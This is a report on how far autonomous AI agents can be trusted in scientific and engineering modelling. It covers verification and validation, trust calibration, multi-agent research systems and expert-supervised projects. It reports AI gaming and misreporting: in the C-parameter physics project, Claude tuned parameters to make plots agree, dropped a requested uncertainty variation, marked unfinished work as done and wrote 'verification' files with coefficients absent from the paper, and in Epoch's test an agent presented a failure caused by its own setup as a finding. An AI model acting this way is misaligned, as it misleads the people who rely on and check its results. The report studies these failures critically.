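# Human-AI teaming in scientific and engineering modelling: how far autonomous agents can be trusted as collaborators

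## What a modelling agent does and how a model is checked

Engineers and scientists use computer models to predict how a physical system will behave, for example how far a bracket bends under a loaded shelf or where injected water travels in an oil reservoir. A model consists of equations and the data that apply them to a particular case, such as shapes, materials and loads. A program called a solver computes the answer. For decades people did almost all the rest of the work, but language models that can run programs now do a growing part of it. "Human-AI teaming" is the usual name for how a person and such an AI system divide the work.

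A modelling agent is a language model that can run code and other tools in a loop to build, run and revise a scientific or engineering model. The steps from a question to a conclusion, called the modelling pipeline, are choosing equations, setting up inputs, solving, checking, interpreting and reporting. Agents can now attempt all of these steps, but people who work with agents disagree about how many a person should hand over.

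### The pipeline, step by step

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) ran the whole pipeline on a small problem. Nine agents, all built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, received one photograph of a steel L-bracket held against a wall. They were given no drawings, dimensions or loads. They produced an engineering report in 22 minutes, for about $1 in model fees. Wilke estimates that a person would take two to four days to do the same job.

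Engineers used to choose the equations themselves by deciding which physics mattered, for example whether a part would spring back after loading or stay bent, whether heat had an effect, and whether anything changed with time. Wilke's design gives that decision to an agent. In *Agentic AI is here*, Møyner, Lie and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF went further, giving an agent a broad description of a wildfire and leaving the method open. The agent searched the literature, chose a model in which grid cells catch fire from their neighbours, found terrain and land-cover data, and wrote the simulation, all in roughly a day. Møyner and colleagues call the result a demo because nobody has compared it with real fires.

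Setting up the inputs takes a person a long time. The bracket agents used the finite element method, which divides a body into a mesh of small pieces joined at points called nodes and computes how each node moves. Their mesh had 171,504 nodes. They estimated the dimensions by comparing the bracket with the hand in the photograph, inferred the grade of steel from its zinc plating, and assumed a load of 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kg) because the part looked like a household shelf bracket. They also had to choose the boundary conditions, which specify where and how the surroundings hold or push the part. A photograph cannot show how firmly screws grip a wall, so the agents tried three versions. Under the same load, the bracket moved 6.59 mm in the stiffest version and 11.15 mm in the loosest.

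Computers have always done the solving, but people used to launch the runs, read the error messages and repair the input files. Agents now routinely do those tasks. JutulGPT, an agent at SINTEF, turns a plain-language description into input for a reservoir simulator, tries to run it, repairs what fails and asks the user when the description is ambiguous.

An engineer would check the output by comparing it with a hand calculation, refining the mesh, or showing the work to a colleague. Wilke assigns most of this checking to other agents, which can reject a result, pass it, or pass it with a warning. These reviewers run on the same language model as the agents they review, and Wilke concedes that this leaves open the question of who checks the reviewers.

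The next step is to interpret the results. The bracket agents reported that the part fails under the assumed load and put its safe load at 46 newtons. They identified thickness as the most effective thing to change and reran the analysis with a thicker bracket. Wilke still requires a registered engineer to review and sign the report.

### How an agent differs from a script

Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, distinguish agents from earlier machine-learning systems, which take an input and make one prediction. An agent combines a language model with memory, planning and tools, evaluates each intermediate result and adapts its next action accordingly.

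The language model only produces text. Everything else happens in the harness, the ordinary software around it that gives it tools, limits its actions and determines which outputs are accepted. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of the harness. *Agent harnesses*, by the software company Modular, describes what happens at each turn of the loop. An engineer might ask for the deflection of a beam. The harness sends the request to the language model with a list of available tools. The language model outputs a request to write an input file, and if the rules permit it, the harness writes the file and returns the result. The language model then outputs a request to run the solver. If the solver stops with an error, the harness passes the message back and the language model writes a corrected file. The loop ends when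 the harness finds a final answer or reaches a limit.

Engineers have long automated simulations with scripts, which also run without supervision but only execute steps written in advance. If a step fails in a way the programmer did not foresee, the script stops or carries the error forward. An agent can read the error message, change the input file and try again, and it can fill in information missing from the request. Agents are useful mostly because they can do this, but it also creates a risk that scripts largely lack, because a change that makes the run succeed may alter the problem the engineer wanted solved.

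### Verification and validation

Modellers had a vocabulary for right and wrong models long before agents existed. *Concepts of Model Verification and Validation* (Thacker, Doebling and colleagues, 2004), a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, describes modelling as a sequence of steps. People first form a conceptual model of some part of reality, which records what matters and what they will ignore. They then express it as a mathematical model, with equations, geometry, supports and loads, and implement that as a computer model.

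Verification checks whether the chosen equations were implemented and solved correctly. Validation checks whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose, and it requires experimental data. Thacker and colleagues put verification first because a mathematical mistake can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. They also say that verification and validation can provide evidence that a model is accurate enough for a particular use, but can't prove that it is correct in all conditions.

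Verification has two parts. In code verification, developers test the solver on problems whose answers they already know. In calculation verification, the modeller estimates the numerical error of one particular run, most often by refining the mesh until the answer stops changing. The US National Research Council, in *Verification* (2012), adds that such a test is meaningful only for a stated quantity. In the bracket model, for example, the deflection was nearly usable, changing by only 2.7% between a coarse mesh and the fine one. The peak stress changed by 29% and was not usable, because it sat at an artificial hard edge in the supports, where the computed stress keeps changing as the mesh is refined.

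An independent reference is an expected result obtained without relying on the model under test, such as a hand calculation, an exact solution or a measurement. The National Research Council contrasts such references with self-convergence studies, which use the code's own finest-resolution run as the reference. Self-convergence is useful because it works on problems too complicated for an exact solution, but it cannot show that the code is solving the wrong problem.

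Two further kinds of check matter with agents. A physics check tests whether results obey physical requirements such as conservation of mass. A fidelity check tests whether the agent set up and solved the model that the person requested. SINTEF's reservoir simulator has physics checks built in, so a run that completes is at least physically admissible. Møyner and colleagues warn that such a run may still differ from what the user meant.

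That difference is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the simulation running and its output plausible, unlike a loud error, which stops the run. Silent errors can also mask each other. When Wilke measured the real bracket, its arms were 150 mm long and 3.0 mm thick, but the agents had estimated 125 mm and 2.5 mm. In simple beam theory, deflection grows with the cube of length and falls with the cube of thickness. Both estimates were one-sixth too low, so under a given load the two errors cancel, and testing only the real bracket's deflection would not have revealed either.

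### A beam with one support too many

A reader can follow each check by hand in a smaller case. A horizontal steel cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end, has length L = 1 m and carries a load P = 1 kN at its free end. Its stiffness depends on Young's modulus, E = 200 GPa, which describes the material, and on the second moment of area, I = 10⁻⁶ m⁴, which describes the shape of the cross-section. The textbook formula for the deflection of the tip, PL³/(3EI), gives 1.67 mm.

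Now suppose the agent also prevents the tip from rotating, so that it can still move down but must stay level. The formula becomes PL³/12EI and the answer drops to 0.42 mm, a quarter of the correct value. An agent could easily make this mistake while repairing a failed run. If a beam has too few supports, it can drift or spin freely, and the solver stops with an error. An agent that adds restraints until the run succeeds may add one too many, and the solver then gives a wrong answer without reporting an error.

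| Check | Beam as requested | Beam as the agent ran it | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run finishes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vertical forces balance | 1 kN down, 1 kN up | 1 kN down, 1 kN up | No |
| Moments (turning forces) balance over all supports | 1 kN·m at the wall | 0.5 kN·m at the wall, 0.5 kN·m at the tip | No |
| Work done by the load equals energy stored in the beam | 0.83 J each | 0.21 J each | No |
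| Answer settles as the mesh gets finer | At 1.67 mm | At 0.42 mm | No |
| Doubling the load doubles the deflection | 3.33 mm | 0.83 mm | No |
| Tip deflection matches PL³/3EI | 1.67 mm | 0.42 mm | Yes |
| Moment at the wall matches PL | 1 kN·m | 0.5 kN·m | Yes |
| Supports in the input file match the request | Wall only | Wall and tip | Yes |

The first six checks fail to catch the error because the second beam obeys the laws of mechanics and the solver has solved it accurately. Code verification would also pass because the code is correct. Only a comparison with something outside the run, either the request or an independent reference, reliably reveals the extra restraint. In a plot of the bent shape, both curves are smooth, but the wrong one levels off at the tip, which an experienced engineer may notice but could miss in a hurry. The error is also dangerous because it halves the moment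 at the wall, and so halves the greatest bending stress that the engineer will design for.

The hand calculation can also mislead, because it is independent only if whoever does it starts from the original request. An agent that misreads the request as saying the tip should stay level will use PL³/12EI, get 0.42 mm, and report that theory and simulation agree.

Even the correct formula can disagree with the real beam, because it assumes a perfectly rigid wall. If the fixing rotates by as little as half a thousandth of a radian under load, the tip drops another 0.5 mm and the true deflection is about 2.17 mm. The model still passes the fidelity check and the hand calculation still agrees with the computer, but both underestimate the deflection by nearly a quarter. Detecting this error requires measuring the real beam, which is what validation does.

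Paez, Simons and colleagues (2007), in *V&V Example Problem*, worked through this difficulty on a hollow, tapered cantilever to illustrate the verification and validation guide of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They treated the fixing as a spring and estimated its stiffness from tests on 20 simpler beams. They then predicted the deflection of ten tapered beams at four points along the length. The predictions came within 10% of the average measurement at all four points, so the model was valid by that criterion. It failed at all four under a stricter, probabilistic criterion that also accounted for variation between the beams. The two results are consistent because validation, as the National Research Council defines it in *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), depends on a tolerance determined by the model's intended use. Someone has to choose that tolerance before the word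 "valid" means much.

### Trust in what, exactly

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automatic navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust in a modelling agent is therefore reliance that matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand.

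Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system instead of covering the whole. Trust in a modelling agent should be specific in this way because a person can rely on the agent for three different things. Trust in execution is reliance on the agent to build and run the model that the person specified. Trust in checking is reliance on its judgement that the result is sound. Trust in scientific claims is reliance on what it concludes from the result, especially its mechanism claims, which state why a result holds and so imply where it should stop holding.

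An agent can succeed at one of these three and fail at another, even on the cantilever, so its record on one is weak evidence about the others. The agent that fixed the tip failed at execution. If it then passed its own result because of the force balance and the mesh study, it failed at checking too. It might still claim correctly that deflection grows with the cube of length because bending dominates, and that the rule should break down for a beam so short and thick that shear matters. Another agent could just as easily run the model flawlessly and check it properly, but explain the result wrongly.

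This report considers four views on how much modelling work to delegate to agents. The first is that agents can take over the whole pipeline, with a person reviewing the finished product. The second is that an expert should supervise the agent while it works, because the expert may notice what the agent's own checks miss. The third is that agents should be given only tasks that deterministic code can constrain. Such code always does the same thing with the same input, so it can reject a result however persuasive the agent's explanation is. The fourth is that agents can run models, but scientific claims should not be accepted from them. The views differ on whether the person in charge can see that a result is wrong, whether agents can check their own models and each other's, whether a person and an agent together do better than either alone, and who is responsible for the result.

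## The case for handing over the whole pipeline

Wilke's bracket agents needed a person only to review and sign their report. People who favour full delegation want this to be normal, mainly because there are too few experts. Willie Padilla, an electrical engineer at Duke University, remembers a colleague describing a hard problem in modelling chemical reactions. Padilla knew that standard deep learning could solve it but had no time to help. That experience led to the lab's work on agents, according to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *“Virtual Scientists” Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025). In cases like this one, no model would be built without an agent.

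Close supervision uses up the same scarce expert hours. If an expert has to approve every step, the agent can work only as fast as the expert can read. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, which is too much for anyone to follow line by line.

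Agents can also try more approaches than a person can. A modeller usually picks one from experience and adjusts it, while agents can write and run a dozen and keep the best. The tasks that agents can complete are also getting longer so quickly that, in a few months, agents may be able to do a step they fail today.

### Debate and selection in AgenticSciML

*AgenticSciML* (Jiang and Karniadakis, 2025) applied this kind of search to scientific machine learning, which uses neural networks to solve or imitate physical models. One common tool, the physics-informed neural network, takes a position and a time as input and outputs a physical quantity such as velocity. Training adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the governing equation. How well this works depends on choices that specialists make largely by trial and error, such as the form of the network and how heavily to weight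 the equation against the boundary conditions.

The user writes a short description of the problem, the constraints and the measure of success. An evaluator agent turns that measure into a test script that gives each candidate solution a single score, and the user approves the plan. A single engineer agent then writes a first solution, which the other agents try to improve over several rounds. The best solution so far always goes into the next round, along with others that three language models choose by vote. For each selected solution, a retriever agent looks for a useful technique in a curated library, and a proposer and a critic debate what to change. The proposer may only analyse the problem in the early rounds of debate, and writes a plan near the end. An engineer agent codes the plan, a debugger repairs crashes, and an analyst studies the logs and plots and writes a report for later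 debates.

The largest gain came on Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that steepens until it is almost a shock. The score was the average of the mean squared errors for the equation, the starting condition and the boundary condition. The first solution scored 0.045 and the best scored 0.000004, which is 11,169 times lower. The best design trained the network in stages, first on the starting and boundary conditions alone, then on the equation as well, and finally with extra sample points where the error was largest. The smallest gain across all six test problems was about tenfold. Some of the designs used a mathematical insight. For example, the agents made one part of a network that computes antiderivatives strictly linear because integration is linear.

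The 11,169-fold improvement is in an average of squared errors, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 106. The baseline was a single attempt by one agent on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas the winner was the best of eight solutions and agents on several other models helped to plan it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from debate and how much from repeated attempts. The agents improved a technique for an equation that people could already solve by other means. Jiang and Karniadakis produced the reference answer with a conventional solver and told the agents not to use such methods.

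On another problem, a Poisson equation on an L-shaped region, the winning design did not work as its proposer intended. It included two special terms to capture the solution's awkward behaviour at the inner corner, but a bug in the engineer agent's code prevented training from adjusting them, so both stayed at zero. The rest of the design still improved the score 927-fold, and nobody could have told from the score that part of the idea was missing.

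### Designing metamaterials at Duke

Padilla's agents had a narrower job. A metamaterial gets its properties from the structure of many small engineered features rather than from its chemistry. Designers have to find a structure that produces the electromagnetic response they want, from a vast number of candidates and with little to guide the choice. The Duke lab already had a method for this. It trained a neural network on tens of thousands of simulated examples to predict a design's response, then started from random designs and worked backwards through the network towards the response it wanted.

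The agents took over the steps a graduate student used to carry out. One organises the data and checks that nothing is missing, another writes the neural network, a third checks the work, and a fourth runs the backwards search. A coordinating agent decides whether the network's error is still falling fast enough or the system needs more simulated data. Dary Lu, the doctoral student who led the project, thought this judgement was probably the hardest part to program.

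The system first tries to reduce the network's prediction error, then to match the target response. The lab compared it with earlier doctoral students who had worked on some of the same problems. Over thousands of trials, the agents did worse than the students on average, but the agents' best designs came very close.

The Duke team responds to the poor average by arguing that a designer needs only one great design. That is fair when someone can tell which design is great, and in this field simulating each candidate can show which one is. But an engineer who wants to know whether a bracket will break has little use for a thousand conflicting analyses without a way to recognise the right one, so for that engineer the average matters a great deal.

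### Self-organising teams in AutoScientists

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) compared their agents with a much tougher baseline, a single agent that could run as many experiments. They were concerned that a single agent tends to pursue one line of thought, and that a central planner divides up the work before anyone knows which directions are promising. AutoScientists has no planner and normally consists of three analyst agents and six experiment agents. In the main tests, all nine ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

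The agents begin by discussing the task on a shared forum and forming teams around research directions. Analyst agents read the log of past experiments, look for untried directions and propose new experiments, which other agents criticise before they are run. Experiment agents take proposals from a queue, change the current best program, run it and record the results, including failures. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, they repeat the run with a different random seed. A team that has stopped making progress, for instance after ten experiments without an improvement, returns to the discussion, where agents can merge, split or replace teams.

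Gao and colleagues tested the agents on three kinds of task, each scored differently. On 24 biomedical machine-learning problems, they ranked the agents against human entries on public leaderboards. AutoScientists averaged the 74th percentile and the single agent, Autoresearch, averaged the 66th. The standard errors were 6 and 7 points, so the gap is not decisive.

The second task was to improve the training of a small language model. Each experiment lasted five minutes, and the score measured how well the model predicted unseen text. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65. Both systems then started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved. Autoresearch found no further improvements in 100 experiments, while AutoScientists found seven in 93, which together improved the score by about half a percent. Gao and colleagues count a recalibration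 of the starting score as one of the seven.

The third result is the most persuasive. The agents modified Kermut, a leading program for predicting how mutations affect proteins, using one dataset on how strongly variants of the coronavirus spike protein bind to a human receptor. The score was a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the predicted order of the variants is perfect. In three runs each, AutoScientists averaged 0.838 and the single agent 0.809. Gao and colleagues then applied the best version, unchanged, to all 217 datasets in the benchmark, nearly all of them new to the agents. The average rose from Kermut's 0.657 to 0.700, which would not have happened if the method had only exploited quirks of the first dataset. The average squared error, which the agents had not tried to reduce, got slightly worse, though by less than the margin of error.

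Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the analysts, the system's rank on a task about drugs that block a channel in the heart fell from the 86th percentile to the 14th. On other tasks a different part mattered most, such as the agents' ability to comment on each other's proposals. The way the agents are organised clearly helps, but it also takes more computation. The comparisons held the number of experiments equal but let AutoScientists use more language-model output than its rival.

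### The growing length of tasks

Newer models have since overtaken those used in all three systems, and supporters of delegation stress the rate of improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this rate by the length of task that an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

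*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is three or four working days, roughly what Wilke allows a person for the bracket. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, so another year at that pace would bring the horizon to nearly seven working weeks.

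The trend has held up better under reanalysis than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute task. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the recent growth, which is far beyond that range.

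A 50% horizon still means that half the attempts fail, and METR chose the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how agents do on work that the company's own researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs a trained model for its users.

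Such a spread makes it risky to delegate a whole pipeline, because one bad step can spoil the conclusion. If an agent gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all six right only 53% of the time. At 79% per step, it will do so only 24% of the time. Real agents may do better because they catch some of their own mistakes, but a high average over separate steps is still a poor guide to how often the whole pipeline will succeed.

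Benchmark horizons are also much longer than AI companies' internal figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate, which is closer to what someone delegating work would want. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark. Both sets of figures are rising, so the disagreement is mostly about when agents will be able to do long pieces of real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the current growth rate of METR's horizons, though according to Naam the internal horizons are growing much more slowly.

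### Where the goal and the score came from

In all three systems described above, people chose the goal and supplied a score that took little computation. Jiang and Karniadakis calculate that the user wrote less than 0.3% of the text in their experiments, excluding text from the agents that wrote code, but the user's share included the problem and the definition of success. The Duke lab picked the problems and had also invented the search method. Gao and colleagues took their scores from existing benchmarks.

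This kind of search needs a score that is quick to compute because most of what it produces is useless. On Burgers' equation, four of the seven later solutions were worse than the first. They did no harm because the test script identified them immediately. Without such a script, an agent that tries eight models has no reliable way to choose between them.

Many modelling jobs have no such score, and agents have had the most freedom in the cases with the least evidence that their results were right. Nobody could give the bracket agents a score, because the analysis was meant to find out something the user did not know. Their report contained wrong dimensions but looked as finished as a correct one would have. An agent also chose the method for the wildfire simulation, which nobody has checked against real fires.

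The models' progress has been uneven in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

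The results so far suggest that full delegation works best where someone has already defined a reliable numerical measure of success. This is a narrower conclusion than that of some researchers, who consider agents unfit for autonomous discovery altogether.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on work that has no ready-made score. It gave them tasks its own staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

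Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which was plausible but an artefact of the setup.

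*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round, though two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Settling for a first attempt is odd for systems whose supposed advantage is that they can try many things. AgenticSciML and AutoScientists avoid this because their harnesses force the agents to keep going, and the agents can use a score to see when they have improved. Epoch's tasks had no such score.

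Supporters of delegation reply that gaps like these have been closing. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, up from its predecessor's 65% in October, although OpenAI's newer model was still at 65%. Results have also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test was new.

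The reply is strong as a forecast, because ruling out full delegation for good means expecting a steep trend to stop. It is weaker as advice for today, because when an agent meets 82% of the requirements, someone still has to find the other 18%, and that may take the very expertise that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. Among OpenAI's own researchers, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to the company's September 2026 figures for the previous six months.

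## The case for an agent supervised by an expert

People who favour supervision expect agents to make mistakes that only an expert will find, but they think the expert still benefits greatly overall. They treat the agent as a fast, tireless junior colleague whose results nobody should use unchecked. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, gives a frank account of working this way. He guided Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, through a piece of original research over the last two weeks of December 2025.

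### A calculation at the level of a second-year student

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter, which is 0 if all the particles fly off along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. The simplest useful approximation considers three particles, for which C is at most 3/4, reached when they share the energy equally and leave at 120 degrees to each other. The predicted distribution drops abruptly to zero at that value. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, so C can exceed 3/4, but the prediction then contains logarithms that grow without limit as C falls towards 3/4.

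This problem region is called the Sudakov shoulder. Physicists usually handle it with resummation, which adds up the largest terms at every level of approximation so that the infinite spike becomes a smooth curve. The calculation starts from a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate parts for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy ("soft") radiation.

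Schwartz chose this problem because he could judge the answer. He was confident that he could do the calculation himself, and the problem resembled the projects he gives to second-year graduate students, where the methods exist, the end point is clear and a supervisor can check every step. He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude written instructions. He would not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on the output of other language models.

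Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved a summary of each task to a file so it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them all in its context. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. Schwartz still had to step in, for example when Claude marked the first stage as finished after 7 of its 14 tasks.

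Much of the work went well. Claude got an old Fortran simulation program running, generated collision events, fitted curves to them and suggested ways to test the agreement. After three days it had a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots. The draft looked professional before Schwartz read it closely.

### The errors Schwartz caught

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the reason they disagreed. The clearest case was the uncertainty band around the final curve. Physicists estimate the effect of the terms they have left out of a calculation by changing certain energy scales in it, typically by a factor of two either way, and seeing how far the prediction moves. An exact result would not depend on these scales. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary the scales for the initial collision, the jets and the soft radiation. Claude decided that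 the variation for the initial collision was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

The band in the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), includes the missing variation and extends about 15–20% on either side of the prediction near the shoulder. Schwartz says the correct plot looks similar to the fake one, so a reader who knew only what such plots usually look like would have had no reason to object to either.

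The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which every later result depended. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the problem at first and then needed hours to confirm it. He corrected it with one instruction, telling Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it should derive that part from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated the later results.

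Claude made many smaller errors. It stated that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy, although the effect depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the three jets. It also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It failed to identify which cross-checks to run, so Schwartz named the standard ones, and each exposed further bugs. Claude took about five minutes on each check he named, while Schwartz thinks a student who had never done one might take two weeks. He also had GPT and Gemini check the derivations. They caught some mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

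The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to figures that Anthropic published with the essay. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight. He estimates that the same paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, and concludes that Claude made his research ten times faster. The project took two weeks, which is six to eleven times faster than his estimate for working alone, so the claim is consistent. But it rests on one physicist's guess about one project, which he chose because it was suitable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells Claude, though the essay reports many faked results, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

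Most of the fortnight went on finding and correcting errors after the draft was complete. With the agent, writing and calculating took little effort, so the remaining work was mostly checking.

### A formula that was easy to check

Six weeks later, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reported a result that needed much less supervision. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to compute the probability that particles will interact in a particular way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called plus and minus. Standard arguments imply that if exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. The physicists had noticed that these arguments don't apply when the gluons' momenta are aligned in a certain special way.

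The physicists worked out the amplitudes for this aligned case by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms. They suspected that a simple formula existed but could not find it. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, an earlier version of ChatGPT had also failed. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said they might have found a trick the next day or never.

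GPT-5.2 Pro found that the expressions become short if one gluon comes in and all the others go out. With some standard factors removed, the amplitudes for three and four gluons are

A₃ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃)

A₄ = ¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

where s₁₂ is the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the momenta of gluons 1 and 2, and so on. From the cases up to six, the model guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Each extra gluon contributes one more factor of the same kind, and half the sum of two signs can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the whole amplitude can only be −1, 0 or 1 too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

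The team could test this answer without following how either model had reached it. The soft theorem, for example, specifies how an amplitude behaves as a gluon's energy shrinks to zero. When this happens to the fourth gluon, A₄ must become A₃ multiplied by ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁), which is easily confirmed from the two formulas. The general formula also satisfies several known relations between amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. Most importantly, the physicists checked by hand that it solves the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure that builds the amplitude for many particles from the amplitudes for fewer. They needed about a week to work through the solution, check it and write the paper.

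Schwartz also had checks, including a comparison with simulated collisions, but Claude could pass that comparison by changing parameters. The gluon formula has no adjustable parameters, and it has to satisfy the recursion for every number of gluons. This kind of check replaces most of the step-by-step reading, because errors in the model's reasoning matter only if they affect the answer, and the check will expose those. No check this simple could confirm Schwartz's final curve, so he had to inspect the steps.

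Easy checks reduce the need for supervision but don't remove it. In the 4 gravitons blog post *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, Matt von Hippel, who used to work in this field, compares the internal model's contribution to a several-month project by an unusually bright student. Senior researchers had already spotted the loophole and worked out the first cases. Von Hippel also complains that the paper and the press release left out the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the models received.

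The remaining work also shifts towards checking. When the same team extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, GPT-5.2 Pro produced the construction and a preliminary draft. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that confirming derivations and preparing the write-up took much of the time between the two papers.

### SINTEF's agents on working simulators

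Engineers can sometimes arrange checks that are nearly as good. Møyner and colleagues at SINTEF used an agent on OPM Flow, an oil-reservoir simulator with about half a million lines of code that operators use on the Norwegian continental shelf. They wanted to change how it connects to its linear solver, the component that solves the large systems of equations inside each simulation. This required coordinated changes to 20 files while keeping the simulator's behaviour exactly the same. They wrote the plan with the agent, reviewed it carefully and let the agent carry it out. Implementation and validation took 30 minutes and turned up no errors.

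In another project, an agent wrote a new linear solver overnight. The researchers specified the main design choices and supplied their own tests and output from an established program. On a representative set of cases, the new solver came close to matching hypre, which specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have developed over decades. The new solver handles a narrower class of problems and borrows many of hypre's ideas, so the agent was mostly adapting a known method.

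Both jobs had a strong reference for checking the work. In the first, the old version of OPM Flow defined correct behaviour. In the second, the established program supplied expected results, and anyone can test a solution to a system of equations by substituting it back in.

The SINTEF team had a harder time with computational geometry. Over a week, one researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write tools that cut, refine and join the three-dimensional grids on which reservoir simulators run. The code could run without errors and still produce the wrong geometry. Finding and fixing these errors took expert knowledge, many visual checks of the grids and several rounds of correction. The researcher kept the code worth maintaining and discarded the rest.

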